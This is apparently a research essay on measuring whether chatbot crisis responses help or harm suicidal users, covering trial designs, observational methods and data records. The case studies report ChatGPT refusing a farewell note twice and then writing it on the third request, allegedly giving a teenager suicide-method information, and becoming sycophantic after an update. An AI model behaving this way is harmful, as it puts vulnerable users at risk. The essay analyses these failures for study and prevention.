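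The National Elf Service, a website that reviews mental health research, questioned the trial's use of only four skills from a much larger treatment and its lack of in-person contact. In an editorial on the trial, Barbara Stanley and Lisa Dixon suggested that the programmes' delivery may have failed, rather than the therapies behind them. Both points could explain why skills training did not help, but not why self-harm rose. People in all three groups used other mental health services about equally, so the programme does not seem to have drawn them away from better care.

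In a passage Gratzer quotes in *From the Editor*, Stanley and Dixon also argued that the trial was probably too small. They reasoned that only 2.5% of participants had a history of self-harm, so most were unlikely to harm themselves. However, the similar percentages on Simon and Shortreed's slides count only self-harm recorded in the previous year. Low statistical power is a better reason to doubt a finding of no effect than a finding of harm, though it does mean the 29% increase may be an overestimate.

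SPOT's participants all had access to specialist mental health care, according to SPRC's *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention*, but many people who confide in a chatbot do not. Because they have nothing else, a short exercise might help them more or discourage them more. Either way, a chatbot that suggests paced breathing to someone with suicidal thoughts offers something close to what SPOT tested, and its developers should not assume that the suggestion is harmless.

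Earlier trials had given intensive therapy to a few hundred motivated volunteers, while SPOT offered something much lighter to thousands of people who had not asked for it. Simon and Shortreed wondered whether they had moved too quickly from one to the other. A company that relies on a small trial of a specialised chatbot to justify a feature in a general one would likewise be applying results to a different intervention and population.

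### What chatbot trials have measured

The best-known small trial tested Therabot, a generative AI chatbot built for therapy. Heinz and colleagues recruited 210 American adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, through advertisements on Meta's platforms. They gave 106 of them Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. After four weeks, PHQ-9 scores, which range from 0 to 27, had fallen by 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 in the waiting-list group, according to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*.

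The 3.5-point difference is large, but some of it may come from using a comparison group that was told to wait. *Zelen design clinical trials* (Simon, Shortreed and DeBar, 2021) explains that people told to wait for a promising treatment may be disappointed and do worse than if they had never heard of it. SPOT avoided this by not contacting its usual-care group.

Staff read Therabot's replies after users had received them, and intervened 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. The trial therefore tested a chatbot with staff oversight, which most users of a general chatbot don't have. It was also far too small and short to measure self-harm. At the rate in SPOT's usual-care group, fewer than one of the 210 participants would harm themselves during the eight-week follow-up.

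Later trials have lasted longer, but the outcomes they measured are not much closer to suicide. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a trial in which access to a generative chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression in new and expectant mothers over a year. *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (ReachMD, 2026) describes another, in which university students had less anxiety after 12 weeks with a conversational AI platform than after group therapy. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that students' loneliness fell faster with an AI tool than without it. These results are relevant to everyday distress but provide little evidence about what happens after someone discloses that they want to die.

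Reviews that focus on suicide have found few trials. *Artificial Intelligence in Suicide Prevention* (2025) includes six randomised trials. Three used machine learning to predict who was at risk, and a fourth used it to identify which veterans would benefit from a particular therapy. In the fifth, counsellors on a Dutch helpline received suggested replies. Only in the sixth, the Koko trial, did software respond directly to people in crisis. That trial measured their use of crisis services.

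In the study of veterans, fewer people had a suicidal event within a year when their randomly assigned treatment happened to match the algorithm's recommendation. The study measured behaviour, but it had only 140 participants and did not involve a chatbot. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low because the trials were small and their results imprecise. They counted 793 participants in total, with fewer than 300 in every trial. Those figures cannot be right if they include the Koko trial, which had 1,580 participants.

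Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, found 11 studies of chatbots, only one of which was a randomised trial, and that was a pilot. Human follow-up has also had little randomised testing. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, implemented human follow-up with a generative chatbot, but an implementation study is not designed to show whether the system reduces harm to users.

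### A trial of two acceptable responses

Suppose a service wants to know whether its chatbot should ask people what might stop them from contacting a crisis line. Chatbots almost never ask this, and the Koko trial gives some reason to think it could help. Clinicians would be content to send a reply with or without the question, so neither group would receive something known to be worse. A trial could run as follows:

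1. Adults whose accounts the researchers can link to hospital and death records become eligible when they first disclose suicidal thoughts. A classifier flags the message and a second model confirms the risk before the chatbot replies. Anyone who says that an attempt is under way gets the service's emergency response and stays out of the trial.
2. Software immediately assigns the account to one of the two responses at random, records the assignment, and keeps it for all later conversations.
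3. Both responses ask about immediate danger, give the same referral and withhold information about suicide methods. One also asks what might make contact difficult and responds to the answer. The underlying model, the banner and any alerts are the same in both groups.
4. Researchers follow everyone through the records for a year and count first episodes of hospital-treated self-harm or suicide, reporting deaths separately as well. An independent team asks a random tenth of each group about suicidal thoughts the next day.
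5. The analysis compares everyone as assigned, including people who closed the app before reading the reply. SPOT used a log-rank test, which compares the number of events in each group with the number expected if both groups had the same risk throughout.
6. An independent board checks for harm on dates fixed in advance, while the company sees no results by group. The board can stop the trial for harm on weaker evidence than it would need to declare a benefit.

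With a 1% yearly risk of hospital-treated self-harm, this trial would need the 35,000 people per group calculated earlier.

SPOT shows how safety checks can mislead. An ethics board had ruled that the checks could not include the outcomes of people who actively declined a programme. Those people had the lowest risk, and nobody could remove their equivalents from the usual-care group because that group had been offered nothing to decline. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 people harm themselves in each group. If 200 people decline the programme and 2 of them harm themselves, the check compares 28 of the remaining 800 (3.5%) with 30 of 1,000 (3.0%). The programme appears to raise the risk by a sixth even though it has no effect.

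At SPOT's last safety check, a comparison of this kind exceeded the alarm threshold. When programmers added the missing people, the result fell below the threshold, and the trial continued. The final analysis still found an increase, but that does not justify the incomplete check. Simon and Shortreed now say that safety checks should include everyone randomised.

### Assigning people at sign-up or at disclosure

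Koko randomly assigned everyone at sign-up, but only about 4% of them later entered the analysis. SPOT assigned people only after a questionnaire had identified a risk, so the programmes were meant for everyone it assigned. Later assignment has a further advantage on a chatbot, because a person may disclose suicidal thoughts two years after signing up, when the service has replaced the model several times.

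For most changes to a reply, the service can assign accounts to versions at sign-up, as Koko did, and keep the versions identical until the user's first disclosure. The software then does not have to assign anyone during a crisis.

When users know about a crisis response in advance, assignment has to take effect before they decide whether to disclose suicidal thoughts. An alert to a trusted contact is the clearest case, because a user who knows that a friend may receive a message might say nothing. Suppose a service has two groups of 100,000 users. Without alerts, 1,000 disclose suicidal thoughts and 30 of those attempt suicide. With alerts, only 800 disclose and 20 of those attempt suicide, but so do 14 of the 200 who now stay silent, for a total of 34.

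Among the 1,000 people who would have disclosed without alerts, attempts rose from 30 to 34 when alerts were used. Comparing only users who disclosed makes alerts appear to help, because the attempt rate in that group is 2.5% with alerts and 3.0% without. To detect the increase, researchers must assign users before they can disclose and then compare all 100,000 in each group, which requires a much larger trial.

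### Offering something people can decline

In an encouragement design, researchers randomly choose who is prompted to do something, such as name a trusted contact or write a safety plan, because they cannot make anyone do it. SPOT used a closely related approach that the statistician Marvin Zelen proposed in 1979. Researchers randomise people first, then ask only those assigned to the new treatment whether they want it.

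The main analysis compares everyone who received the prompt with everyone who did not. This measures the effect of adopting the prompt, including any harm to people it annoys or upsets. Simon and colleagues regard refusals as part of the result, since a programme that few people accept will do little good.

It is tempting to go further and estimate the effect of the feature itself. Suppose that a prompt raises the share of users with a trusted contact from 2% to 12%, and that 2.9% of the prompted group harm themselves, compared with 3.0% of the others. Dividing the difference in self-harm by the difference in take-up gives:

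0.1 percentage points ÷ 0.10 = 1 percentage point

On this calculation, naming a contact cut the risk by one percentage point among the people the prompt persuaded. The calculation assumes that the prompt had no other effect, so it would be wrong if a kind message comforted people who ignored the feature. It also doesn't cover the 88% who still had no contact. Simon and colleagues advise against adjusting results this way to predict what would happen if more people accepted, because those who refuse may respond differently.

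An encouragement design suits voluntary, low-risk features. It is less useful for testing a change to the chatbot's reply, because the service can give one group the new reply directly.

### Introducing a response in stages

A company that has already decided to launch a new crisis response everywhere, or cannot launch it everywhere at once, can still learn about its effect by launching it region by region in random order. If 40 regions switch in groups of eight, one group every three months, researchers can compare regions that have switched with those still waiting during the same months. If they compared each region only with its own past, they would credit the new response with any fall in self-harm that was happening anyway.

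Brown, Wyman and colleagues (2007), in *The role of randomized trials in testing interventions*, proposed a version of the waiting-list trial for suicide prevention, called the dynamic wait-listed design. An ordinary waiting-list trial has two start dates, so the comparison ends when the second group starts. Their design spreads the start over several periods, and each period adds a new comparison. They describe its use in 32 schools to test gatekeeper training.

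A staged rollout across regions would suit a response that depends on local services, such as a direct transfer to a counsellor at a nearby crisis centre. Centres need time to train staff, so some regions would have to wait even without an experiment. The design is less suited to slow outcomes. A user might disclose in February under the old response, return in March under the new one, and attempt suicide in April, making it hard to attribute the outcome to either response. Each stage also leaves fewer regions under the old response for comparison.

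### Switching the whole service back and forth

Randomly assigning individual users can hide a problem that appears only when everyone gets the new response. For example, suppose a crisis line can answer 100 calls an hour. It would receive 90 calls an hour if every user got the old response and 110 if every user got the new one. In a trial that splits users equally, it receives 45 calls from one group and 55 from the other. It can answer all 100, so the new response looks like a success. After the full launch, the line receives 110 calls an hour and can't answer ten of them.

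To test whether a chatbot's crisis response affects helpline congestion, a service can give all users in a region the same response on a given day, choosing at random which of two responses each day gets. Researchers then compare waiting times and unanswered calls between the two kinds of day. They should leave out the first few hours after each switch, since callers from the previous day may still be in the queue.

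This design works for effects that appear and fade quickly. It is a poor way to study suicide attempts, because people who come back on another day may receive both responses before an attempt occurs.

### Showing that a new response is no worse

A company may prefer a new response for reasons other than preventing more suicide attempts, such as reducing unwanted police visits or taking up less of crisis lines' time. It then needs to know that the change does not increase self-harm by more than a small amount, which a non-inferiority trial is designed to test.

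Researchers choose that amount, the margin, before they see any results. Suppose that 3.0% of people harm themselves after the old response and the margin is 0.3 percentage points:

| People per group | Self-harm, old response | Self-harm, new response | 95% interval for the difference, in percentage points | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 150 | 152 | −0.63 to 0.71 | Not shown |
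| 50,000 | 1,500 | 1,520 | −0.17 to 0.25 | Yes |

The two trials find the same tiny difference, but only the larger one excludes an increase of 0.3 points.

Sloppy conduct is more dangerous in a trial meant to rule out harm than in one that looks for a benefit. If many users leave before reading the reply, or receive both versions by mistake, the groups become more alike and a harmful response can appear safe. Assigning users to a version as late as possible reduces this risk.

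Testing each new response only against the latest version can also hide a gradual increase in harm. Suppose a company replaces its response five times, and each new version truly raises the share of people who harm themselves by 0.25 percentage points. Each version could pass its own trial, yet the share would have risen from 3.0% to 4.25%. Including the same reference response in every trial would reveal the cumulative increase.

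### Repeat users, shared accounts and several chatbots

People with suicidal thoughts often return to the subject. If the service chose between two responses at random for each conversation, only one in eight people with four such conversations would get the same response every time. Any later suicide attempt by the others would follow a mixture of both responses. Each person should therefore be randomly assigned one response for all their conversations, and the analysis should count each person once, from their first disclosure.

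Heavy users have more opportunities to disclose a crisis, so researchers can randomise within bands of usage to make sure that both groups contain similar numbers of them. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), an experiment in which people temporarily gave up AI assistants, grouped participants by how intensively they used AI and how long they had held their accounts, then randomised within those groups.

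Accounts do not always correspond to individual people. A parent and a teenager may share one, so researchers could take the outcome from the wrong person's hospital records. Someone may also have separate accounts for home and work. If a fifth of participants use a second account that the software assigns independently, a tenth of all participants will be in both groups. The service can exclude accounts it knows are shared, but only using information from before assignment. Exclusions based on later information could unbalance the groups, since one response might make people more likely to open a new account.

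People's use of other companies' chatbots is harder to deal with. The researchers who asked people to give up AI assistants listed 36 web addresses for common ones, and a user who dislikes one chatbot's answer can open another within seconds. If both groups often get similar advice elsewhere, the difference between them will shrink. Researchers should not exclude people who leave for a competitor, because the response may have driven them away. Hospital records and death registers still cover these people after they leave, but the service's own logs do not.

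### When the model changes during the trial

A company is unlikely to freeze its chatbot for a year. If it updates the model for both groups on the same day, the comparison is still fair, but the result is an average over two models. If only one group gets the update, researchers can't separate the effect of the crisis response from that of the new model. Trials of a lasting choice, such as whether to ask about barriers, will therefore stay useful longer than trials of one model's exact wording.

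A less obvious error arises when a company also changes the share of users in each group. Companies often give a new version to more people as they gain confidence in it. In this invented example, the two responses are equally good, but an update to the underlying model halves the risk in both groups. On the same day, the company moves from an equal split to giving nine in ten new participants the new response:

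| | Attempts after the old response | Attempts after the new response |
|---|---|---|
| Joined before the update | 200 of 5,000 (4.0%) | 200 of 5,000 (4.0%) |
| Joined after the update | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) | 180 of 9,000 (2.0%) |
| Total | 220 of 6,000 (3.7%) | 380 of 14,000 (2.7%) |

The new response prevents no attempts. It appears to prevent about a quarter of them in the totals only because more of its users joined after the update. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing the groups within each period and then combining the results, which here correctly shows no difference.

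## What can be learned without randomising anyone

Services have changed their crisis responses many times without running a trial, and some users receive a crisis response while others do not. Researchers with access to logs and health records can learn from those differences. But the two groups of users are hard to compare, because those who receive a crisis response were usually in more danger to begin with.

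### Why crisis responses can look harmful

A service shows crisis responses to people it judges to be at risk, and those people are more likely to attempt suicide whatever the chatbot does. Epidemiologists call this confounding by severity. In this invented example, a banner cuts the risk of an attempt by a fifth for everyone who sees it:

| What users disclosed | Saw the banner | Of these, attempted suicide | Did not see it | Of these, attempted suicide |
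|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passive wish to be dead | 2,000 | 16 (0.8%) | 8,000 | 80 (1.0%) |
| A plan or intent | 8,000 | 320 (4.0%) | 2,000 | 100 (5.0%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 336 (3.4%) | 10,000 | 180 (1.8%) |

Comparing users within each level of severity, which is called stratifying, shows the banner's benefit, whereas the totals make it appear to nearly double the risk. Each row contains half of the 20,000 users, so weighting the rows equally gives a single fair comparison of 2.4% with the banner and 3.0% without it.

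Two levels of severity are too crude for real data. Among users with a plan or intent, the classifier may catch the most desperate and miss those who write calmly. If the users who saw the banner would have had a 6.5% risk without it, a reduction of a fifth would bring their risk to 5.2%. The banner would then look slightly harmful even after stratifying by severity, because the users who weren't shown it had a risk of 5.0%.

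Researchers also have to measure severity before the chatbot replies. A reply that asks directly about plans will move some people from the first row to the second, so grouping users by what they said afterwards would mix the effect of the reply with the risk that prompted it.

With optional features, the bias can run the other way. People who nominate a trusted contact have somebody to nominate, which may itself protect them. The people in most danger may also be the least willing to sign up. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) questioned 202 adults who had recently struggled with their mental health and had turned to a chatbot for comfort or advice. The more severe their problems were, the less they wanted a chatbot to escalate a crisis. Simply comparing people who sign up with people who don't would therefore probably make OpenAI's Trusted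 Contact feature look more effective than it is. Michigan Public reports that OpenAI told NPR adoption was good but did not share how many people had signed up.

### Surveys that link chatbots to distress

Recent surveys of chatbot users have the same problem. Varadarajan and colleagues found that people who had thought about suicide in the past year reported more reliance on the chatbot and more chatbot behaviour that could facilitate harm than people who had not. Chatbots may respond worse to people with suicidal thoughts, but those people also raise dangerous subjects more often, which gives a chatbot more chances to respond badly.

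Among Ontario students in grades 4 to 12, using AI for emotional support was associated with psychological distress, according to Medical Dialogues. The survey took place at one point in time, so distress may have led students to use the chatbot, rather than the chatbot causing the distress.

*AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort*, a small clinical audit in Nigeria, comes closer to measuring suicidal behaviour. Clinicians asked 28 patients about stress from technology and assessed suicidality with the C-SSRS. Twelve patients reported stress related to AI, and three of those said their suicidal thoughts had worsened after a chatbot seemed to reject or invalidate them. These reports are a good reason to study cold or dismissive replies, but they can't show that the chatbot made the patients worse, because they are three patients' own explanations and the audit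 had no comparison group of similar patients who received warmer replies.

### Comparing users on either side of a threshold

A classifier that triggers a banner at a fixed score creates a better comparison. If the banner appears at 80 out of 100, users who score 79 and 81 are almost equally at risk, but only those who score 81 see it. A regression discontinuity design uses this sudden change:

1. Researchers find each user's first message to score 75 or more and keep the users whose score was no higher than 85. None of them has seen the banner before.
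2. They use hospital and death records to find out who attempted suicide in the following year.
3. They fit one line relating score to risk for users below 80 and another for users at 80 or above.
4. They extend both lines to 80 and measure the gap between them.

The lines are needed because risk rises with the score even over a narrow range. For example, the risk without a banner might be 1.5% at a score of 75, 2.0% at 80 and 2.5% at 85, and the banner might lower it by 0.3 percentage points. Users below the threshold of 80 would then have an average risk of 1.75% and users above it 1.95%, so comparing the averages would make the banner look harmful. At the threshold, the lines reach 2.0% and 1.7%, and the difference between them is the correct effect of 0.3 points.

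This design assumes that risk would have risen smoothly through 80 without the banner. The assumption fails if users can control which side of 80 they fall on. Users don't see their scores, but some may learn which words bring up the banner and avoid them. Researchers can look for an unusually large number of users just below 80, and check that age and past use are similar on both sides. They also need to know whether anything else changes at 80. If the same score switches the user to another model, the gap measures the combined effect of the banner and the switch.

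Chatbot users keep writing, so someone who scores 79 today may score 90 tomorrow and see the banner then. If 40% of the users just below the threshold see it later and benefit equally, the gap in risk shrinks from 0.3 points to 0.18. Dividing 0.18 by 0.60, the difference in the share of users who see the banner, recovers the 0.3. Classifying people by their highest score would be a mistake, because the banner may influence what they write next.

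The estimate applies only to users who score near the threshold, so it doesn't show what the banner does for someone who scores 99 after describing a plan. Many users near the threshold may also be false alarms, who would not have made an attempt even without the banner. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that risk in chatbot use develops over days or weeks and rarely appears at a single tipping point, so a score based on one message may miss much of the danger.

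The design also needs far more people than a randomised trial, which could detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.7% with about 32,000 people per group. Fitting sloping lines makes the estimate at the threshold less precise, so if scores are spread evenly, the design needs four times as many people, or about 127,000 on each side. If 40% of users below the threshold see the banner later, that figure rises to roughly 340,000, all with scores between 75 and 85. Even a very large service might struggle to find that many users whose health records it could link.

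### Before and after a model update

When a company updates its model for everyone at once, there is no threshold to use and nobody left on the old version. Researchers can instead use an interrupted time series, which compares what happened after the update with what earlier trends predicted:

cases in month t = a + b × t + c × (1 after the update, 0 before) + d × (months since the update)

Here a is the starting level, b the existing trend, c the immediate change at the update and d any change in the trend afterwards.

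For example, suppose hospital-treated self-harm in a fixed group of users falls by two cases a month, from 120 in the first month to 98 in the twelfth. The trend predicts 96 cases in the thirteenth month, but after an update there are 90, and the count then keeps falling by two a month. The update's effect is six fewer cases a month. Comparing the monthly average for the year before the update with that for the year after would give a fall of 30, which is five times as large.

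The calculation cannot separate the effect of the update from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts of mental health harm that people had sent to a support group. Only 86 accounts gave a date, and in most of those the harm began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update to GPT-4o had made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with users. But ChatGPT also gained memory across conversations that month, and more people were using chatbots. The group began collecting accounts in August, when events from the spring and summer were fresh in people's minds. The cluster is therefore a reason to investigate the update but poor evidence that it caused the harm.

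Data from a comparison group can rule out some of these explanations. If self-harm fell among ChatGPT users but not among similar users of a chatbot that had no update, a seasonal change would be a less likely cause. Researchers should also fix the group of users in advance, because if they counted only the people the service flags each month, a new classifier could change the result.

### Regions that switch at different times

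When a crisis response reaches some regions before others, researchers can compare the changes in each, using difference-in-differences. In this invented example, only Region A switches between the two periods:

| Hospital-treated self-harm per 100,000 users | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A, new response | 60 | 54 | −6 |
| Region B, old response | 62 | 59 | −3 |

The estimated effect is three fewer cases per 100,000, assuming Region A's rate would also have fallen by three without the new response. Researchers can make this assumption more believable by showing that the regions' rates moved together for several years beforehand, though they may still have diverged later.

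Companies rarely choose the order of a rollout at random. A company may start where crisis lines have spare staff, or where regulators have pressed it hardest. Those places may also be expanding mental health care, and researchers would then wrongly attribute the resulting improvement to the new chatbot response. Rolling it out to regions in random order would avoid this.

Comparing a region that has just switched with one that switched earlier can also hide an effect that grows over time. Suppose a response prevents two cases per 100,000 in its first six months and four in the next six. When Region B switches, six months after Region A, its rate falls by two. Region A's rate falls by another two in the same months, so comparing them gives an effect of zero. Region B should instead be compared with a region still using the old response.

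### Why national suicide rates cannot settle it

The effect of chatbots is hard to detect in national statistics because suicide rates change a great deal for other reasons. Varadarajan and colleagues note that the US rate rose by 37% from 2000 to 2018, before ChatGPT existed. According to Elbarbary and colleagues, it rose by 5% from 2020 to 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only in the last weeks of that period.

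One product's effect would also be small compared with the national total. Suppose a million Americans tell one chatbot about suicidal thoughts in a year, and 1,000 of them would die by suicide. Even a new crisis response that prevented a tenth of those deaths, saving 100 lives, would lower the national total of nearly 49,000 by only 0.2%. Chance alone typically moves a total of that size by about 220, and an early and a later count of American suicides in 2025 differ by nearly 300.

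The research on 988 could compare states by how many more calls they answered. A similar study of a chatbot would need data on how many people in each state used it in a crisis, and when. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a nationally representative survey of people aged 12 to 21 about using chatbots for mental health advice. Repeating such a survey by state and by product would help, but people who use several chatbots would still make it harder to isolate the effect of any one.

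### Starting from the people who were harmed

In a case-control study, researchers compare what happened earlier to people who attempted or died by suicide with what happened to similar people who did not. This design suits rare outcomes. If 1% of users who disclose suicidal thoughts attempt suicide within a year, researchers would have to follow 20,000 of them to observe 200 attempts. A case-control study could compare those 200 people with, say, 800 controls.

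Suppose researchers want to know whether it helps for a chatbot to ask what stops someone from seeking help:

| | Chatbot asked | Chatbot did not ask | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted or died by suicide | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Controls | 160 | 640 | 800 |

The odds ratio is (30 × 640) ÷ (170 × 160), or 0.71, so people whose chatbot asked had lower odds of an attempt. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 1.08, so the result is uncertain even with 200 cases.

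The choice of controls matters more than the arithmetic. All the controls in this example had disclosed suicidal thoughts of similar severity, to the same model, in the same month. If researchers chose ordinary users as controls instead, they might find that 80% of the people who attempted suicide had received a crisis response, compared with 1% of controls. The odds ratio would be 396 because the model gave crisis responses to people who were already in danger.

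Researchers should read each control's history only up to the date of the matched person's attempt or death, because controls keep chatting after that date and so have more chances to be asked. They should not match on anything the reply may have changed, such as the length of the conversation. The people who code the transcripts should not know who died, because knowing can make any conversation seem full of warnings.

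Getting the transcripts is harder. A company can search its own logs but may not know which users died. A coroner or hospital knows about the death or injury but not which chatbot account the person used. Families may know both, but only if they find the conversations. Sophie Rottenberg's parents learned of her chatbot conversations months after her death, when her best friend asked to see her laptop.

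Relying on families who come forward would badly distort the sample. Of 1,000 people who died after using a chatbot, say 100 had received a dangerous reply. If half of those 100 families share the transcripts but only 1% of the other 900 do, researchers will have 59 transcripts, and 85% of them will contain a dangerous reply, although the true figure is 10%. A fair study would start from every recorded death in a population and look for chat histories in the same way for each.

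### The death of Sophie Rottenberg

Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, gave NPR a log of nearly 1,800 pages in which Rottenberg had asked ChatGPT to act as her therapist. According to NPR's account, carried by Michigan Public, she told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts, and it advised her to seek professional support, make a safety plan and contact 988. It is unclear whether she contacted 988, and her human therapist did not know she was suicidal.

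The log is strong evidence that a chatbot can refer someone to help while that person hides the danger from everyone who could provide it. Ursula Whiteside, who read the log for NPR, thought ChatGPT should have explored why Rottenberg did not want to tell her therapist. Chatbots in the audit by Nepal and colleagues almost never asked about such barriers. The log also shows that a safeguard can fail when a user repeats a request. ChatGPT twice refused to write Rottenberg a farewell note, then wrote one the third time she asked.

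Reiley believes that without the chatbot, her daughter, Rottenberg, would have confided more in people and "might be alive today". That is plausible, but we cannot confirm it from the log. People hid suicidal thoughts from their therapists long before chatbots existed, so Rottenberg might have told nobody even without one.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods (Los Angeles Times, 2025). OpenAI responded in November that ChatGPT had directed him to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times" (Insurance Journal, 2025). The company denied that ChatGPT caused his death and said he had told the chatbot that he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it.

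The Washington Post found 74 warnings against suicide in account data from the family's lawyers, according to The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*. This differs from the count of referrals, but both figures could be right because a warning is not the same as a referral. The family also says in its complaint that OpenAI's monitoring flagged more than 200 of the teen's mentions of suicide, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

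If these figures are even roughly right, the service repeatedly detected the danger and recommended help. It would have scored well on a count of referrals, but that count would not have captured the family's central allegation, that the same chatbot also gave him dangerous help. A lawyer for the family told PolitiFact that it was disingenuous of OpenAI to shift liability. OpenAI also says in its filing that he described reaching out to trusted people who ignored him. If so, advice to contact trusted people needed to address that experience.

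His earlier suicidal thoughts mean he was already at high risk, so his death after using ChatGPT is weaker evidence of its influence than it would be if he had no such history. But a person at high risk can still be harmed by a bad reply.

Outsiders have had trouble checking either side's account. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the complaint used selective portions of the chats and that the company filed the transcripts under seal. In a December update, OpenAI said the family had chosen to keep only some of the transcripts sealed.

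### What a collection of cases can tell us

Lawsuits can force companies to hand over evidence that researchers could not otherwise obtain. A San Francisco judge coordinated 13 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', partly so that they could share the process of obtaining evidence, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes the families' fight, which was still going on in December 2026. A verdict would decide whether OpenAI was legally responsible in a particular case, but it would not establish how often the company's crisis responses fail.

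The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the number of people harmed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports eight new complaints from states and five from private plaintiffs in one week of October. The states had coordinated their suits, which shared lawyers and long identical passages, and some of the week's complaints did not concern suicide. A count of lawsuits would also miss Rottenberg's death, because her parents chose not to sue.

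Incident databases are little better. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) looked for reports of chatbots encouraging, or failing to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users. After excluding duplicates and general warnings, it found one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025, but this count depends on which deaths attract attention. Including two broad reports, such as OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal ideation, raised the assessed harm by a factor of at least 10,000, but the higher figure includes people the chatbot may have helped.

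Press coverage is selective too. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* reports at least three suicides or suicide attempts to which relatives or clinicians believed a chatbot had contributed, but urges caution because the interpretations came from journalists and families. Of the 185 accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed, 11 mentioned suicidal ideation and four mentioned a death by suicide. The researchers present these cases as an early warning, not an estimate of how common such harm is.

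A coroner's investigation has one advantage over all these sources because it begins with a death rather than an accusation against a company. If coroners routinely looked for chatbot conversations and recorded when they found none, their findings could supply the cases for a fair case-control study. If they look only when a relative raises the subject, their findings will have the same bias as the lawsuits.

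Even if investigators judged every death correctly, they would not count the people a crisis response had saved. Suppose a million users disclose suicidal thoughts, and 2,000 of them would die without any crisis response. One response prevents 600 of those deaths but causes 100 others, so 1,500 people die. Another prevents only 50 and also causes 100, so 2,050 die. The investigators would attribute 100 deaths to each response, although the first reduced deaths by 500 and the second increased them by 50.

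Survivors' accounts cannot show whether chatbots save lives. Ajmani and colleagues recruited their 53 respondents through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a non-profit, so they could not hear from anyone who had died. Some respondents may have survived because of the chatbot, while others would have survived without it, and they may not know which is true of them.

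## What services would have to record, link and publish

To study harm, researchers have to link a chatbot service's records of its crisis responses to later records from crisis lines, hospitals and death registers. The service has to start saving these records before anyone is hurt.

### The event record

Whenever a message suggests a risk of suicide, the service could save one row of data, called an event record. Each row needs a random user number that stays the same across conversations, plus these fields (the entries are invented):

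| Field | Example | Question it answers | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 23:40 | Did the response come before the injury? | Researchers may blame a response for an earlier attempt |
| Model and safeguard versions | Model 7.2, classifier 14, banner 3 | Which crisis response was in use? | A model update looks like an effect of new wording |
| Risk score | 78, with a banner threshold of 80 | How much danger did the service detect before replying? | Nobody can compare users just above and below the threshold |
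| Experimental arm | B, assigned 9 January | Which response did the software assign? | Intention-to-treat analysis is impossible |
| Reply type | Asked about barriers to help | What did the chatbot do? | Nobody knows whether the arms really differed |
| Referral shown | 988 button, visible for 40 seconds | Could the user see the referral? | A banner that failed to load looks like one the user ignored |
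| Click | Tapped "text" at 23:42 | Did the user try to make contact? | A failed attempt to reach help looks like no attempt |
| Later messages | Four, then closed the app | Did the user keep talking? | The service overlooks people who stop disclosing |
| Return visits | Two days later, no sign of risk | Did the crisis come back? | One person with five crises looks like five people |

The type of reply a user receives may not match their assigned experimental arm. Software may assign someone to a response that asks about barriers, but the model may not ask. If that happens to 30% of users, the trial's results may be disappointing because many people never received the response being tested. Researchers need records of the assigned arm to compare people fairly and of the reply type to explain the result.

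A service that saves only flagged messages permanently loses those that scored just below the flagging threshold. It could instead save a row for every message scoring 60 or more and for a random 1 in 1,000 of the rest, along with the sampling rate.

None of these fields contains the user's own words, which limits the damage if the data leaks but also means nobody can correct a wrong label later. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text of a small random sample in a more secure store, where clinicians can check the labels.

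Services would also have to keep event records long enough for a trial to use them. OpenAI keeps its safety summaries only for a limited time, which makes sense for notes that influence a chatbot's replies. But a trial that follows people for a year and then waits for death records needs its event records for about two years.

### Four ways to find out what happened next

Of the four sources, only follow-up surveys can measure suicidal thoughts, but they miss people who don't answer. Health records can show injuries treated in hospital, and death registers can show suicides.

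Services can use referral codes to track whether users reach a crisis line. When a user taps a button to text the line, the service can attach a random code to the first message. The crisis line then records whether a counsellor replied and how long the conversation lasted, and sends the codes and results to researchers, not to the chatbot company. For phone calls, each arm of a trial could show a different number that forwards to the same crisis line. The line would count the calls to each number without identifying anyone.

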